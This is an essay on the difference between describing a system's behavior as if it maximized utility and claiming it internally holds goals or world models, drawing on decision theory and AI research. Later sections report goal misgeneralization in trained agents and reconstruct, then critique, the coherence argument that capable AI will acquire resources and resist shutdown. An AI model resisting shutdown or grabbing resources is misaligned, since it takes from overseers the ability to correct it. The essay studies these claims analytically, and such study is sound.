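# As-if descriptions of behavior and claims about internal structure

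## Describing behavior and describing what is inside

People who study firms, animals and computer programs often describe a system by the goal it seems to pursue and the knowledge it seems to have. Such a description can predict very accurately what the system will do and still be wrong about how the system does it. Economists, decision theorists and AI researchers have proved many theorems about when a system can be described this way. These theorems do not in general support the further conclusion that the system holds the goal or the knowledge somewhere inside it. Whether a particular system does is a separate question with its own kinds of evidence.

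The classic illustration is the expert billiard player in Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). Friedman proposed that one could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he shoots as if he knew the formulas for the best directions of travel, could judge the angles by eye and could calculate almost instantly. Friedman did not think that players do this. He was confident in the hypothesis because a player who could not somehow reach much the same result would not be an expert. When asked how he does it, the player may say that he "just figures it out". Friedman also supposed that leaves grow as if each one sought the most sunlight, and that firms behave as if they knew their cost and demand curves and solved for the highest return. There is a further reason to expect this of firms, since businesses whose habits happen to agree with profit maximization will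 prosper and expand, while others will lose resources.

Friedman was answering critics who objected that businessmen make no such calculations. His answer is somewhat persuasive for predicting markets, but his essay also includes a case where it is inadequate. Under basing-point pricing, all the sellers in an industry quote delivered prices calculated from the same few locations, wherever the goods ship from. An economist can predict when this practice will appear by assuming that firms seek the highest returns by any means, including monopoly. But an antitrust lawyer wants to know whether the firms conspired, and the evidence for that is in documents such as letters and memoranda. Friedman accepted that a hypothesis that predicts the market well may not help the lawyer.

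Part of the trouble is that one phrase can express several claims. Mäki points out in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions* that "profit maximization" can mean managers' motive, a calculation they carry out, or behavior that results in maximum profit regardless of motive or calculation. "As if" can likewise introduce either a fiction that nobody believes, as with the leaves, or a guess about a real cause that further research ought to check.

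### Policies, utilities and world models

A *policy* is the complete rule linking what a system has observed to what it does, however the system arrives at it. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines it as a mapping from the task and the history of observations and actions so far to probabilities over the next action. The rule is complete in that it covers even histories the system has never encountered, so an observer only ever sees part of it.

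A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that higher numbers mark preferred outcomes. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is given the action. An action with a 0.3 chance of an outcome worth 10, and otherwise nothing, has expected utility 3, so it beats a sure outcome worth 2. For whole policies, in the notation of Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, the quantity to maximize is

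E[u] = Σ Q_π(τ) · u(τ),

where the sum runs over complete courses of events τ, u(τ) is the utility of each, and Q_π(τ) is the probability that the agent's world model gives it under policy π. To say that a system maximizes expected utility is therefore to credit it with two things, a utility function and a world model.

A *world model* is something that can be used to predict the effects of actions on the environment. It can be false. For example, Levine imagines a delivery drone whose map marks a highway as the delivery address. Zhu notes that the term now also covers video generators and learned simulators. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes criteria for world models in neural networks, but these concern only the present state of the world and leave the effects of actions to later work, so a network could meet them and still lack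 most of what planning needs.

An *as-if claim* is the claim that a system's behavior matches what some model or utility function would produce. A *structural claim* is the claim that some part of the system is, or plays the role of, that model or utility function. Friedman made an as-if claim about the billiard player. The matching structural claim is that something in the player's nervous system plays the role of the formulas. That may be true, but we can't tell from the quality of his shots.

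### Five claims of increasing strength

Many claims are possible between the weakest as-if claim and the strongest structural one. The five claims below are about world models, and one can make a similar series for goals.

1. The behavior *fits* a model: some pairing of a world model with a utility function would produce it. Even choosing at random may qualify, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out. Give every outcome the same utility and no choice is ever a mistake.

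2. The model is *recoverable*: an outsider can compute it by querying the policy, without looking inside. Take a program whose known aim is to cure a patient, a case adapted from Levine. Treatment A cures with probability p if a hidden condition is present, and treatment B cures with probability q if it is absent. Tell the program that the condition has probability α, and raise α from zero. A program that chooses well will switch from B to A where αp = (1 − α)q. If the switch comes at α = 0.25, its choices imply that p is three times q.

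3. The system *encodes* the model: one can read the information off its internal state. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B walk through grid mazes written out as text. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity. The better probes named the contents of a cell correctly about 70% of the time, and on average placed the goal within two squares of its true position.

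4. The system *uses* the model: changing the encoded information changes behavior in the way its content predicts. The standard example is a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Its internal record of the board, as Arghal and colleagues recount, has a causal role in its predictions.

5. The system runs *explicit search* over the model: it generates several options, scores them against a stored objective and acts on the best. A conventional chess program does this when it lays out possible moves and replies, scores the resulting positions and plays the move that leads to the best one.

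Each step up needs its own evidence. Past behavior can support a claim of fit, and recovering a model takes answers to well-chosen questions, many of them about situations that never came up. Neither kind of evidence involves opening the system. Li and colleagues make the point with tic-tac-toe: one can write a program that predicts every next board perfectly from a table of move sequences, and it seems unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game. Richens and colleagues are similarly careful about their own theorem, which concerns recovery. They write that it shows a world model "encoded in the agent's policy" and does not show any specific use of it, such as planning. (Their "encoded" is the "recoverable" of the list above, a difference in wording that is easy to miss.)

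Experiments have shown that a system does not always use the information encoded in its parts. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image-processing networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count with high accuracy from the parts of the network that correspond to the objects, but patching those parts (overwriting their activity with activity from another run) no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites similar work on human vision, in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorized it.

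The maze experiment by Arghal and colleagues gave mixed results. When they patched a single layer at the positions they had probed, the model's behavior did not change. Its choices did shift when they patched all layers at once, either at the positions holding the grid or just before the answer. So the model certainly uses information about the grid somewhere, but whether it uses the particular map that the probes found is still open.

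The list is also not a strict chain of implication. If a system encodes an excellent map but plans badly with it, an outsider who queries the policy may fail to recover the map. Richens and colleagues mention this as a drawback of their method compared with probing.

### Three programs in a corridor

A toy example shows how much the difference can matter. A corridor has five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5, with food in cell 5. Three programs all move right and stop at the food.

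The first is a table with five entries: go right in cells 1 to 4 and stop in cell 5. The second follows a rule: step toward the stronger smell and stop where the smell peaks. The last is a planner with a stored goal and a map of which cells connect and where the food is. It lists the possible routes, picks the shortest one that reaches the goal and takes the first step.

Nobody could tell these programs apart by watching them in this corridor. The same utility function fits the behavior of all of them, although only the planner contains anything that functions as a map and a goal. For example, the function could give 10 points for reaching food and subtract 1 for each step. From cell 3, going straight to the food then scores 10 − 2 = 8, while starting with a step to the left scores at best 10 − 4 = 6.

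Each program now starts in cell 3 in two separate tests, each with one change. In the first, the food moves to cell 1. In the second, the food stays in cell 5, a wire fence separates cells 3 and 4, and a new side passage leads from cell 1 around to cell 5. The smell passes through the fence, but the only route to the food begins with two steps away from it. The planner's behavior depends on whether its stored goal is "food" or "cell 5", and on whether its map includes the change.

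| Program | Food moves to cell 1 | Fence between cells 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-entry table | Fails: walks to empty cell 5 | Fails: pushes against the fence |
| Smell rule | Finds the food | Fails: stays at the fence |
| Planner, goal "food", new map | Finds the food | Takes the passage to the food |
| Planner, goal "cell 5", new map | Fails: walks to empty cell 5 | Takes the passage to the food |
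| Planner, either goal, old map | Fails: walks to empty cell 5 | Fails: pushes against the fence |

With an outdated map, the planner does exactly what the table does in both tests, so failing them does not show that a program has no map or goal. Passing them does not show that it has either. The smell rule finds the moved food without any map. It would also pass the second test if the wall were airtight, because the smell could then reach cell 3 only through the passage and would lead the program around the wall. A larger table, with entries for every arrangement of food and fence, could match the best planner in both tests.

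Psychologists have run tests like these on animals since Edward Tolman's maze experiments with rats. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, distinguish tests that change the rewards from tests that change which actions lead where, for example by blocking a passage. They compared learning methods in simulated mazes. A learner that stores only the long-run value of each place cannot adjust to either change without fresh experience of the affected routes. A learner that stores the immediate effects of each action, and works out values when it has to choose, can adjust to both immediately. An intermediate method, the successor representation, stores how often the learner can expect to visit each place in the future. It copes with new rewards but fails many tests in which the routes change.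 So an animal's heading straight for a moved reward does not show that it plans over a map.

The difference between "food" and "cell 5" also arises in trained AI systems. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding obstacles. Agents that had learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze likewise went to the corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A memorized list of moves cannot explain the CoinRun result, since the levels varied and the agents handled new ones. Either a stored goal of reaching the right-hand end or a trained habit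 of moving right and jumping over obstacles would explain it. Langosco and colleagues make an as-if claim in their definition, that the agent "appears to optimize a different reward".

Passing many tests might prove more about the inside of a system than passing one or two, and some theorems try to make that idea exact. They differ from the older *representation theorems*, which start from preferences or choices that meet certain conditions and derive a formula that describes them. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, yields a utility function whose expected value ranks gambles just as the agent does. A *selection theorem* describes what kinds of agent a process such as evolution or training will favor. Wentworth (2021) introduced that name in *Selection Theorems*, and one of the questions he lists for such theorems is whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like internal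 architecture. Some results carry both labels. Wentworth counts the coherence theorems as selection theorems; they show that any strategy that no other strategy beats is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. But he adds that they connect the utility function to the agent's workings only through equivalent behavior. Other theorems start from a stronger premise, that the agent succeeds under many changes. In Levine's example, a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater will chill the room it used to warm, so an agent that kept succeeding through such rewirings would have to keep track of which mechanism does what. Even then, Levine notes, the theorem extracts a model from the agent's responses and leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents that model inside.

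## What representation theorems prove about beliefs and desires

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem of 1944 concerns choices between *lotteries*. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 20% chance of a car and an 80% chance of nothing. The theorem applies to an agent whose preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms:

1. *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
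2. *Transitivity.* If the agent finds p at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then the agent finds p at least as good as r.
3. *Continuity.* If q ranks between p and r, some gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q.
4. *Independence.* If the agent prefers p to q, the agent also prefers a gamble that yields p with probability α and otherwise r to one that yields q with probability α and otherwise r. This holds for every r and every α above zero. If the agent is indifferent between p and q, the agent is indifferent between the two gambles as well.

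The theorem is that preferences over lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them, meaning that the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when the first lottery's expected utility, Σ p(x)u(x), is at least as high. The mathematics is not in dispute. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote the theorem in the formal language Lean 4 so that a computer could check each step of the proof.

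The axioms exclude some preferences that many people have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents a puzzle due to the economist Maurice Allais, using a draw from 100 tickets. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with 33 tickets for $2,500, 66 tickets for $2,400 and one for nothing. Many also prefer 33 tickets for $2,500 to 34 tickets for $2,400. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires 0.34·u($2,400) to exceed 0.33·u($2,500), and the second requires the reverse. No utility function over these sums of money fits both preferences, although one can be made to fit any behavior if we are freer to choose what counts as an outcome.

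### From choices to numbers

The proof shows how to derive the utility numbers from preferences. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, a traveler prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, and we assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, then Bangkok gets 0.75.

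Peterson, in *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*, likewise starts from a best and a worst outcome. Continuity guarantees that every other outcome is as good as some gamble between those two, and the outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. Independence then lets us swap any outcome inside a lottery for its matching gamble. For example, suppose Cardiff is best, Amsterdam is worst, and Bangkok is as good as a 0.75 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. A lottery with a 0.5 chance of Bangkok and otherwise Amsterdam is then as good as a 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, and its expected utility is also 0.375. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome, and the agent prefers a higher chance to a lower one, so ranking lotteries by expected utility reproduces the agent's ranking.

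The choice of 0 and 1 for the endpoints was arbitrary. With 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would get 4, which is again three quarters of the way up. In general, if u represents the preferences by the expected utility rule, then so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. We therefore call u *unique up to positive linear transformation*. The ratio between two differences in utility is the same on every scale, but the ratio between two utilities is not. Cardiff is five times as good as Amsterdam on the second scale, while on the first the comparison is meaningless because Amsterdam has a utility of 0. We also can't compare utilities between travelers, since two travelers could make all the same choices even if one loves Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

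We calculated the 0.75 from the traveler's indifference, so citing the number as the reason for the indifference would be circular. The proof holds whether she had a number in mind or went by a rule of thumb about flight times.

### What Savage added

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, the probabilities are given. Outside games of chance, people mostly have to rely on their own beliefs about what is likely. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem covers such cases, and it derives both the agent's probabilities and the agent's utilities from preferences.

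Savage distinguished *states* of the world, which the agent cannot control, from *outcomes*, which the agent cares about. An *act* is any assignment of outcomes to states. For example, going out without an umbrella yields a pleasant walk if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. The agent ranks all acts, including some that nobody could perform, such as one that yields a miserable wet walk in dry weather.

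Savage imposed six axioms on this ranking. It must be complete and transitive. When two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states must not affect which act the agent prefers. The agent must rank outcomes the same way in every state it considers possible, and which of two events it prefers to bet on must not depend on the prize. The last two axioms are more technical. The agent must prefer some act to another, and for any strict preference between two acts, it must be possible to divide the states finely enough that changing either act's outcome in any one part does not reverse the preference.

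Beliefs are inferred from preferences between bets. If someone would rather stake a prize on rain than on dry weather, we may suppose that she thinks rain more likely, and Savage adopted this as the definition of "more likely". To get a number, we compare the bet on rain with bets on a draw from 100 tickets that she considers equally likely to win. If she is indifferent between staking the prize on rain and staking it on any 70 of the tickets, her probability for rain is 0.7. The axiom about dividing states ensures that such comparisons can be made to any degree of precision.

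Savage proved that preferences meeting his axioms fit expected utility maximization with exactly one probability function P and a utility function that is again unique up to positive linear transformation. P can't be rescaled, because probabilities must add up to 1. But P is unique only if we assume, as the formula does, that the agent combines beliefs and utilities by the expected utility rule and that each outcome has the same utility in every state. If we drop either assumption, other beliefs fit the same preferences equally well.

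### Five accounts of the same bets

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that preferences satisfying the axioms also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Elliott, in the recent draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, works through that example and adds several more. (Philosophers call a degree of belief a *credence*.)

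Suppose an agent's preferences imply a probability of 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for dry weather. One bet yields 10 units of utility if it rains and 0 otherwise, a second yields 5 in either case, and a third yields 10 if it stays dry and 0 otherwise. Their expected utilities are 7, 5 and 3.

In Zynda's rival account, the agent's credence in any event is 9p + 1, where p is the standard probability, so the credence is 7.3 for rain and 3.7 for dry weather. The agent also values bets by a different rule, multiplying each utility by the corresponding credence, subtracting the utility once, and adding up the results. The bet on rain then has the value (7.3 × 10 − 10) + (3.7 × 0 − 0) = 63, which is nine times 7. Every other act also gets nine times its expected utility, so the ranking is the same. The new credences are not probabilities, however, because those for rain and dry weather add up to 11, while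 the credence in a certainty is 10.

A second rival keeps the expected utility formula and genuine probabilities but lets utilities depend on the weather. This agent thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, at 0.5 each. Its utilities are the original ones multiplied by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 in rain and by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 in dry weather. The bet on rain is worth 0.5 × 14 = 7, as before, but the agent cares more than twice as much about what happens in rain as in dry weather. Savage's axioms do not exclude this agent, who still prefers 10 to 5 in any weather.

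The table includes two more accounts, one of which multiplies where the standard rule adds. In the other, the agent's credence is the square of the standard probability, and a separate attitude to risk takes the square root, which restores the original weight.

| Account | Credence in rain | Credence in dry | How the agent values an act | 10 if rain | Sure 5 | 10 if dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
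| Standard | 0.7 | 0.3 | Expected utility | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Zynda's | 7.3 | 3.7 | As standard, minus each utility once | 63 | 45 | 27 |
| Multiplicative | 5.01 | 2.00 | Raise each credence to the power of the utility, then multiply | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Weather-dependent utility | 0.5 | 0.5 | Expected utility, with utilities × 1.4 in rain and × 0.6 in dry | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Risk attitude | 0.49 | 0.09 | Worst payoff, plus the possible gain times the square root of the credence in it | 7 | 5 | 3 |

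The weather-dependent account is the most damaging because it can even change which weather the agent thinks is more likely. If the credences are 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for dry weather, and utilities are multiplied by 7/3 in the rain and 3/7 in dry weather, the values are still 7, 5 and 3. So the preferences don't determine whether the agent thinks rain is more likely than not.

The medical program in the previous section illustrates the same problem. We could infer from its choices that treatment A's chance of success was three times treatment B's only because we knew its aim was to cure the patient. A program that assigned the two treatments equal chances of success, but assigned three times as much value to curing the hidden condition, would switch at the same point.

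### The missing premise

Zynda concluded that being representable as having subjective probabilities need not be the same as having them. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) develop this into a general argument against using the theorems to say what beliefs and desires are, or to show that people ought to maximize expected utility. They observe that we can represent the machine at a local bank as a human teller "with a tireless work ethic" without concluding that it is one.

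In their second case, Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility. A blow to the head then gives him all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now firmly believes that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, yet he prefers and carries out the plan that keeps her safe. Savage's construction uses only preferences, so it gives the same P and u as before the injury, even though those functions no longer describe what Holmes believes or wants.

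Meacham and Weisberg accept that such a mind may be impossible because beliefs and desires must shape preferences, but they reply that this objection adds a premise about psychology to the theorem. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, had used the name *Representation Accuracy* for the premise that if an agent's preferences fit expected utility maximization with a unique probability function and utility function, then those functions are the agent's actual degrees of belief and utilities.

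Meacham and Weisberg argue that nobody can defend this premise in a useful form. If it is an empirical claim, it describes actual people poorly, because they often violate the axioms, as with Allais's tickets, and other psychological theories predict their choices better. One could restrict the claim to people whose preferences do satisfy the axioms, but psychologists have hardly any evidence about such people, who might satisfy the axioms in many different ways. If the premise is instead true by definition, so that "degree of belief" means whatever number Savage's construction yields, then anyone who has degrees of belief automatically maximizes expected utility, and the advice to do so is empty.

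This is a convincing account of what the theorems leave open, but it doesn't settle whether the premise is ever true of some agent. The empirical half of the dilemma depends on the evidence about human beings, and the evidence could be better for another kind of agent.

Christensen himself objects that beliefs affect more than choices. A character in a film grows more afraid as he becomes more confident that a stranger is in the house. Patients who are confident that they have taken an effective drug often improve, and this placebo effect has nothing to do with choosing the best option. If a belief were only a disposition to bet in certain ways, its connection to fear would be a mystery. Christensen even thinks we can coherently imagine a being that weighs evidence but has no preferences. An account of someone's beliefs that fits her choices perfectly might therefore fit the rest of her psychology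 badly, and the fit with her choices need not settle whether the account is correct.

Christensen still hoped to save the argument that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, so he proposed a replacement premise, *Informed Preference*: a rational agent ought to prefer to stake a desirable prize on whichever event she thinks more probable. Meacham and Weisberg answer that many credences that violate the laws of probability also satisfy this premise. Any function that ranks events in the same order as a probability function p satisfies it, including Zynda's 9p + 1.

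A more modest option is to conclude only that a rational agent acts as if she maximized expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg think this "gives up the game", since it just says that her preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, which the argument assumed at the start. That criticism is fair if the aim was to justify a rule for thinking, but it seems too harsh if the aim is prediction, because the theorem replaces an endless list of preferences with two functions that one can store and calculate with. On either view, one can infer from the preferences alone only that they match those of some possible expected utility maximizer.

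### Is there a further fact?

*Constructivists*, in Elliott's terminology, respond instead that there is no gap. They hold that preferences are fundamental and that probabilities and utilities are ways of describing the pattern of those preferences. The philosopher Patrick Maher, whom Christensen quotes, called probability and utility "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". Constructivists can therefore accept Representation Accuracy, because they think there is nothing beyond the preferences for the functions to represent. On their view, we can infer directly from the agent's ranking of bets that the agent's credence in rain is 0.7.

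The drawback is that the statement then contains no more information than the ranking. A constructivist can't cite the credence as a cause of the bets or use it to predict whether rain would surprise the agent. They would also find it hard to explain why 0.7 is a better answer than 0.5 with weather-dependent utilities, except by saying that it is more convenient.

Economists have a version of this dispute. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, define *behaviorism* as the view that preferences and beliefs in economic theories are merely redescriptions of behavior, and *mentalism* as the view that they are real phenomena, comparable to electrons. Their main opponents are Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued in 2008 for a "mindless economics" in which only choices count as evidence and two theories with the same implications for choice are the same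 theory.

Whether preferences satisfy the completeness axiom depends on what a preference is. If preferences are simply choices, completeness holds automatically, because a person offered two things will end up with one or the other. It can fail if a preference is a judgment that one thing is better, since a person may have no judgment about how two things compare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take preference to be a judgment that explains choice.

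Dietrich and List reply that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. An economist could likewise use only choices as evidence and still hold that they are evidence of something mental. Their positive argument has three premises. The best theories of economic decisions include functions that play the role of preferences or beliefs. In any normal science, researchers provisionally accept the things their best theories require, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. Economics is a normal science. Dietrich and List conclude that economists should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real.

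The argument is valid and supports a stronger conclusion than the theorems do, but it depends heavily on which theories count as "best". A theory on which leaves seek sunlight also includes something that plays the role of a preference, but we don't conclude that leaves want anything, because botanists have a better account of how they grow. Whether the argument applies to an agent therefore depends on whether a theory with beliefs and preferences explains that agent better than its competitors do, which a representation theorem cannot show. The argument also doesn't single out expected utility theory. If prospect theory, a rival from psychology, explains people's choices better, then the argument supports whatever mental states prospect theory includes. Dietrich and List are defending states that play a certain role, perhaps in simplified form. They don't claim to have located anything in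 the brain, and they reject replacing economics with neuroscience.

An example from the economist Amartya Sen supports Dietrich and List's case. A dinner guest who likes big apples politely takes the medium one from a choice of large, medium and small. When only the medium and the small are left, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of apples explains both choices. The guest might be following a norm of politeness, or might have complicated preferences about apples in particular settings. Dietrich and List suggest telling such explanations apart by what the guest reports and does in new situations. That will often work when an observer has seen only a few choices. It helps less with the five accounts of the rain bets, which agree on every possible act in Savage's framework. Separating those accounts requires evidence other than preferences between acts.

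### Different notation or different psychology

Some of the five accounts may not be rivals. A table has the same length in inches as in centimeters, and Zynda's 7.3 might likewise be 0.7 in unfamiliar units. Alan Hájek considered this objection in 2008 and gave what he called a "flat-footed" reply, that the laws of probability require credences to add up and Zynda's do not add up. Elliott answers that credences are states of a person, probably patterns of connections in the brain, and that only the functions we use to describe them can obey or break the laws of probability. Hájek's reply works only if at most one set of numbers can correctly describe a person's credences.

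One of the solutions Zynda suggested was to treat degrees of belief as purely qualitative. On that view, someone really does think rain more likely than not, but the exact number is an artifact. Meacham and Weisberg object that this discards too much, because we could no longer say that someone thinks one thing *much* more likely than another. Such differences seem to explain things like how long a person hesitates before placing a bet.

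Elliott's proposal keeps the quantities fixed but lets the notation vary, as we can with length. Lengths in meters add up when we lay two rods end to end. If we instead recorded each length as 10 raised to the number of meters, we would have to multiply. The laws of physics would look different but would still describe the same rods. Similarly, two theories of decision describe the same psychology, roughly, if we can translate each part of one into the corresponding part of the other by relabeling its scale, without changing which combinations of beliefs and utilities lead to which preferences.

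Zynda's account and the multiplicative one pass this test. We can turn 0.7 into 7.3 or 5.01 by a fixed formula that applies to every credence, and leave the utilities alone. The weather-dependent account fails. Its utility for a payoff of 10 is 14 in the rain and 6 in dry weather, and no relabeling of a single scale can turn 10 into both. The risk account differs from the standard one as well, since it has an extra part, the attitude to risk, which could vary while the credences stayed fixed. (One could read the credence and the risk attitude together as a more detailed account of what the standard theory calls credence, but even then 0.49 by itself would not mean what 0.7 meant.)

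This seems the most useful of the replies, because it shows which part of the problem is real. Zynda's example has had much of the attention, but on Elliott's account it is only a difference in notation, while the weather-dependent example remains a problem. Elliott says explicitly that having credences takes more than having the right preferences. A realist of this kind may therefore infer a credence of 0.7 from the bets only if they also know that the agent values outcomes equally in all weathers and that no separate attitude to risk is at work. The bets cannot establish either, since all five accounts predict the same bets.

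## Utility functions that fit any behavior, and how to rule them out

No utility function over sums of money fits the popular choices with Allais's tickets. But if an outcome is instead a complete history, meaning everything a system observes and does from start to finish, then any behavior fits some utility function. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this point in 2018, in reply to the idea that mathematics alone shows that intelligent machines will pursue goals.

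The construction is short:

1. Take the system's complete policy, so that we know what it would do next after any sequence of events.
2. Assign utility 1 to every complete history in which each action is the one the policy would choose, and 0 to every other history.
3. Compare policies. The system's own policy gets utility 1 for certain, whatever the environment does. No policy can get more, and one that acts differently in any situation it might reach has a lower expected utility.

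A utility function can also give 1 point for each action that matches the robot's policy, but it has to stop giving points at the first mismatch. Otherwise a robot whose policy is to switch itself off after two steps would get 2 points for following it, but could get more by skipping the off switch and then going back to matching the policy.

The five-entry table in the corridor, pushing uselessly against the fence, therefore maximizes expected utility, as do a robot that only twitches and a program that always picks the option labeled "A". We wouldn't ordinarily say that any of these pursues a goal. We also learn nothing new from the utility function, because we need the whole policy to write it down. The traveler's 0.75 for Bangkok was more useful, since we could get it from one choice and use it to predict others.

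### Goals and mistakes

Machine learning researchers had met a similar problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program observes behavior and infers a reward function that assigns numbers to actions in situations. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted in 2000 that many reward functions can explain the same behavior. In the extreme case, a constant reward fits any behavior, as a constant utility function does.

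Watching an optimal agent in many different environments can remove much of this ambiguity, but watching isn't enough if the agent makes mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all of the agent's biases and errors. A planner and reward function together fit a policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that fits. The proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever the reward function is.

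For example, suppose a chess player loses every game. All of these explanations predict every move equally well:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Winning is good | Tries to get the reward, with human errors |
| Losing is good | Tries to avoid the reward, with the same errors |
| Nothing matters | Makes these moves whatever the reward |
| 1 for each move the player in fact makes, 0 for the rest | Picks the move with the highest immediate reward |
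| −1 for each move the player in fact makes, 0 for the rest | Picks the move with the lowest immediate reward |

The fourth row is essentially Shah's construction. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Running the planner on the reward generates the policy, so no explanation that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. The last three rows take only a few lines of code to build from the policy, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The second row differs from the first by two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether the player likes winning or losing.

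These results hold in any programming language in which a few basic operations can be written briefly. It is a conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones. The argument is that a sensible explanation must specify human biases in great detail. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the problem remains without it, because the explanation with both signs reversed would still be about as simple as the sensible one.

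People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others want and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could learn these assumptions from behavior alone. A program that infers human preferences would need some of them too.

### The coherence argument

Many writers on AI risk have nevertheless argued from theorems about rational choice to the conclusion that advanced AI will pursue goals. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces the argument to Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. One can reconstruct it as follows:

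1. If an agent violates the axioms of expected utility theory, someone could offer it a series of trades that leaves it worse off, by its own standards, for certain.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not be exploitable in this way.
3. So they will satisfy the axioms and, by a representation theorem, behave as if they maximize expected utility.
4. Their utility will depend on outcomes in the world, such as how much money someone has, and not on arbitrary details of their own actions or of the past.
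5. A capable system that maximizes utility of that kind will consistently steer toward certain outcomes, and will tend to acquire resources and resist being shut down.

The fourth premise, which often goes unstated, restricts what utility may depend on. Without it, the third step is true of the twitching robot, and nothing about resources or shutdown follows. Bales separately notes that the third step need only be an as-if claim, which is enough for prediction.

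A series of trades like the one in the first premise is called a *money pump*. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a software assistant that buys its user a gym membership. The assistant agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for evenings only, when they could have had an ordinary membership for $5, which wastes at least $52 a year. If the assistant would also pay a small fee to switch back to the $5 membership, the gym could repeat the trades and collect the fee each time.

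This is a loss only if the assistant's preferences are about money and gym access. Grace points out that it might instead prefer that exact sequence of deals, or prefer talking to the sales program over ending the conversation. Similarly, a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has spent money to end up where she started, but no one thinks the airline exploited her. So we can't use a money pump to establish the fourth premise, because we need something like that premise to recognize a money pump.

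Requiring that utility depend only on the state of the world at a single moment would exclude some ordinary goals. Someone who wants to win a race fairly cares about what happened on the course, and a snapshot of the finish line might look the same if she had taken a shortcut. But if utility can depend on the complete history, some utility function fits any behavior. We need a restriction between these two, and we have to choose it based on what we know about the system or about how people build such systems.

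### Avoiding exploitation without maximizing

The first premise also has problems. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems cited for it and found that none states it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage aren't about exploitation. *Dutch book* arguments do show that someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability can be led to accept bets that are certain to lose money, but they put no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It states that no other policy beats a given policy exactly when the given policy maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities that are all above zero. This resembles Wentworth's description of the coherence theorems, but the theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. When critics objected to his use of the term "coherence theorem", Thornley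 replied that the premise is false however the term is used.

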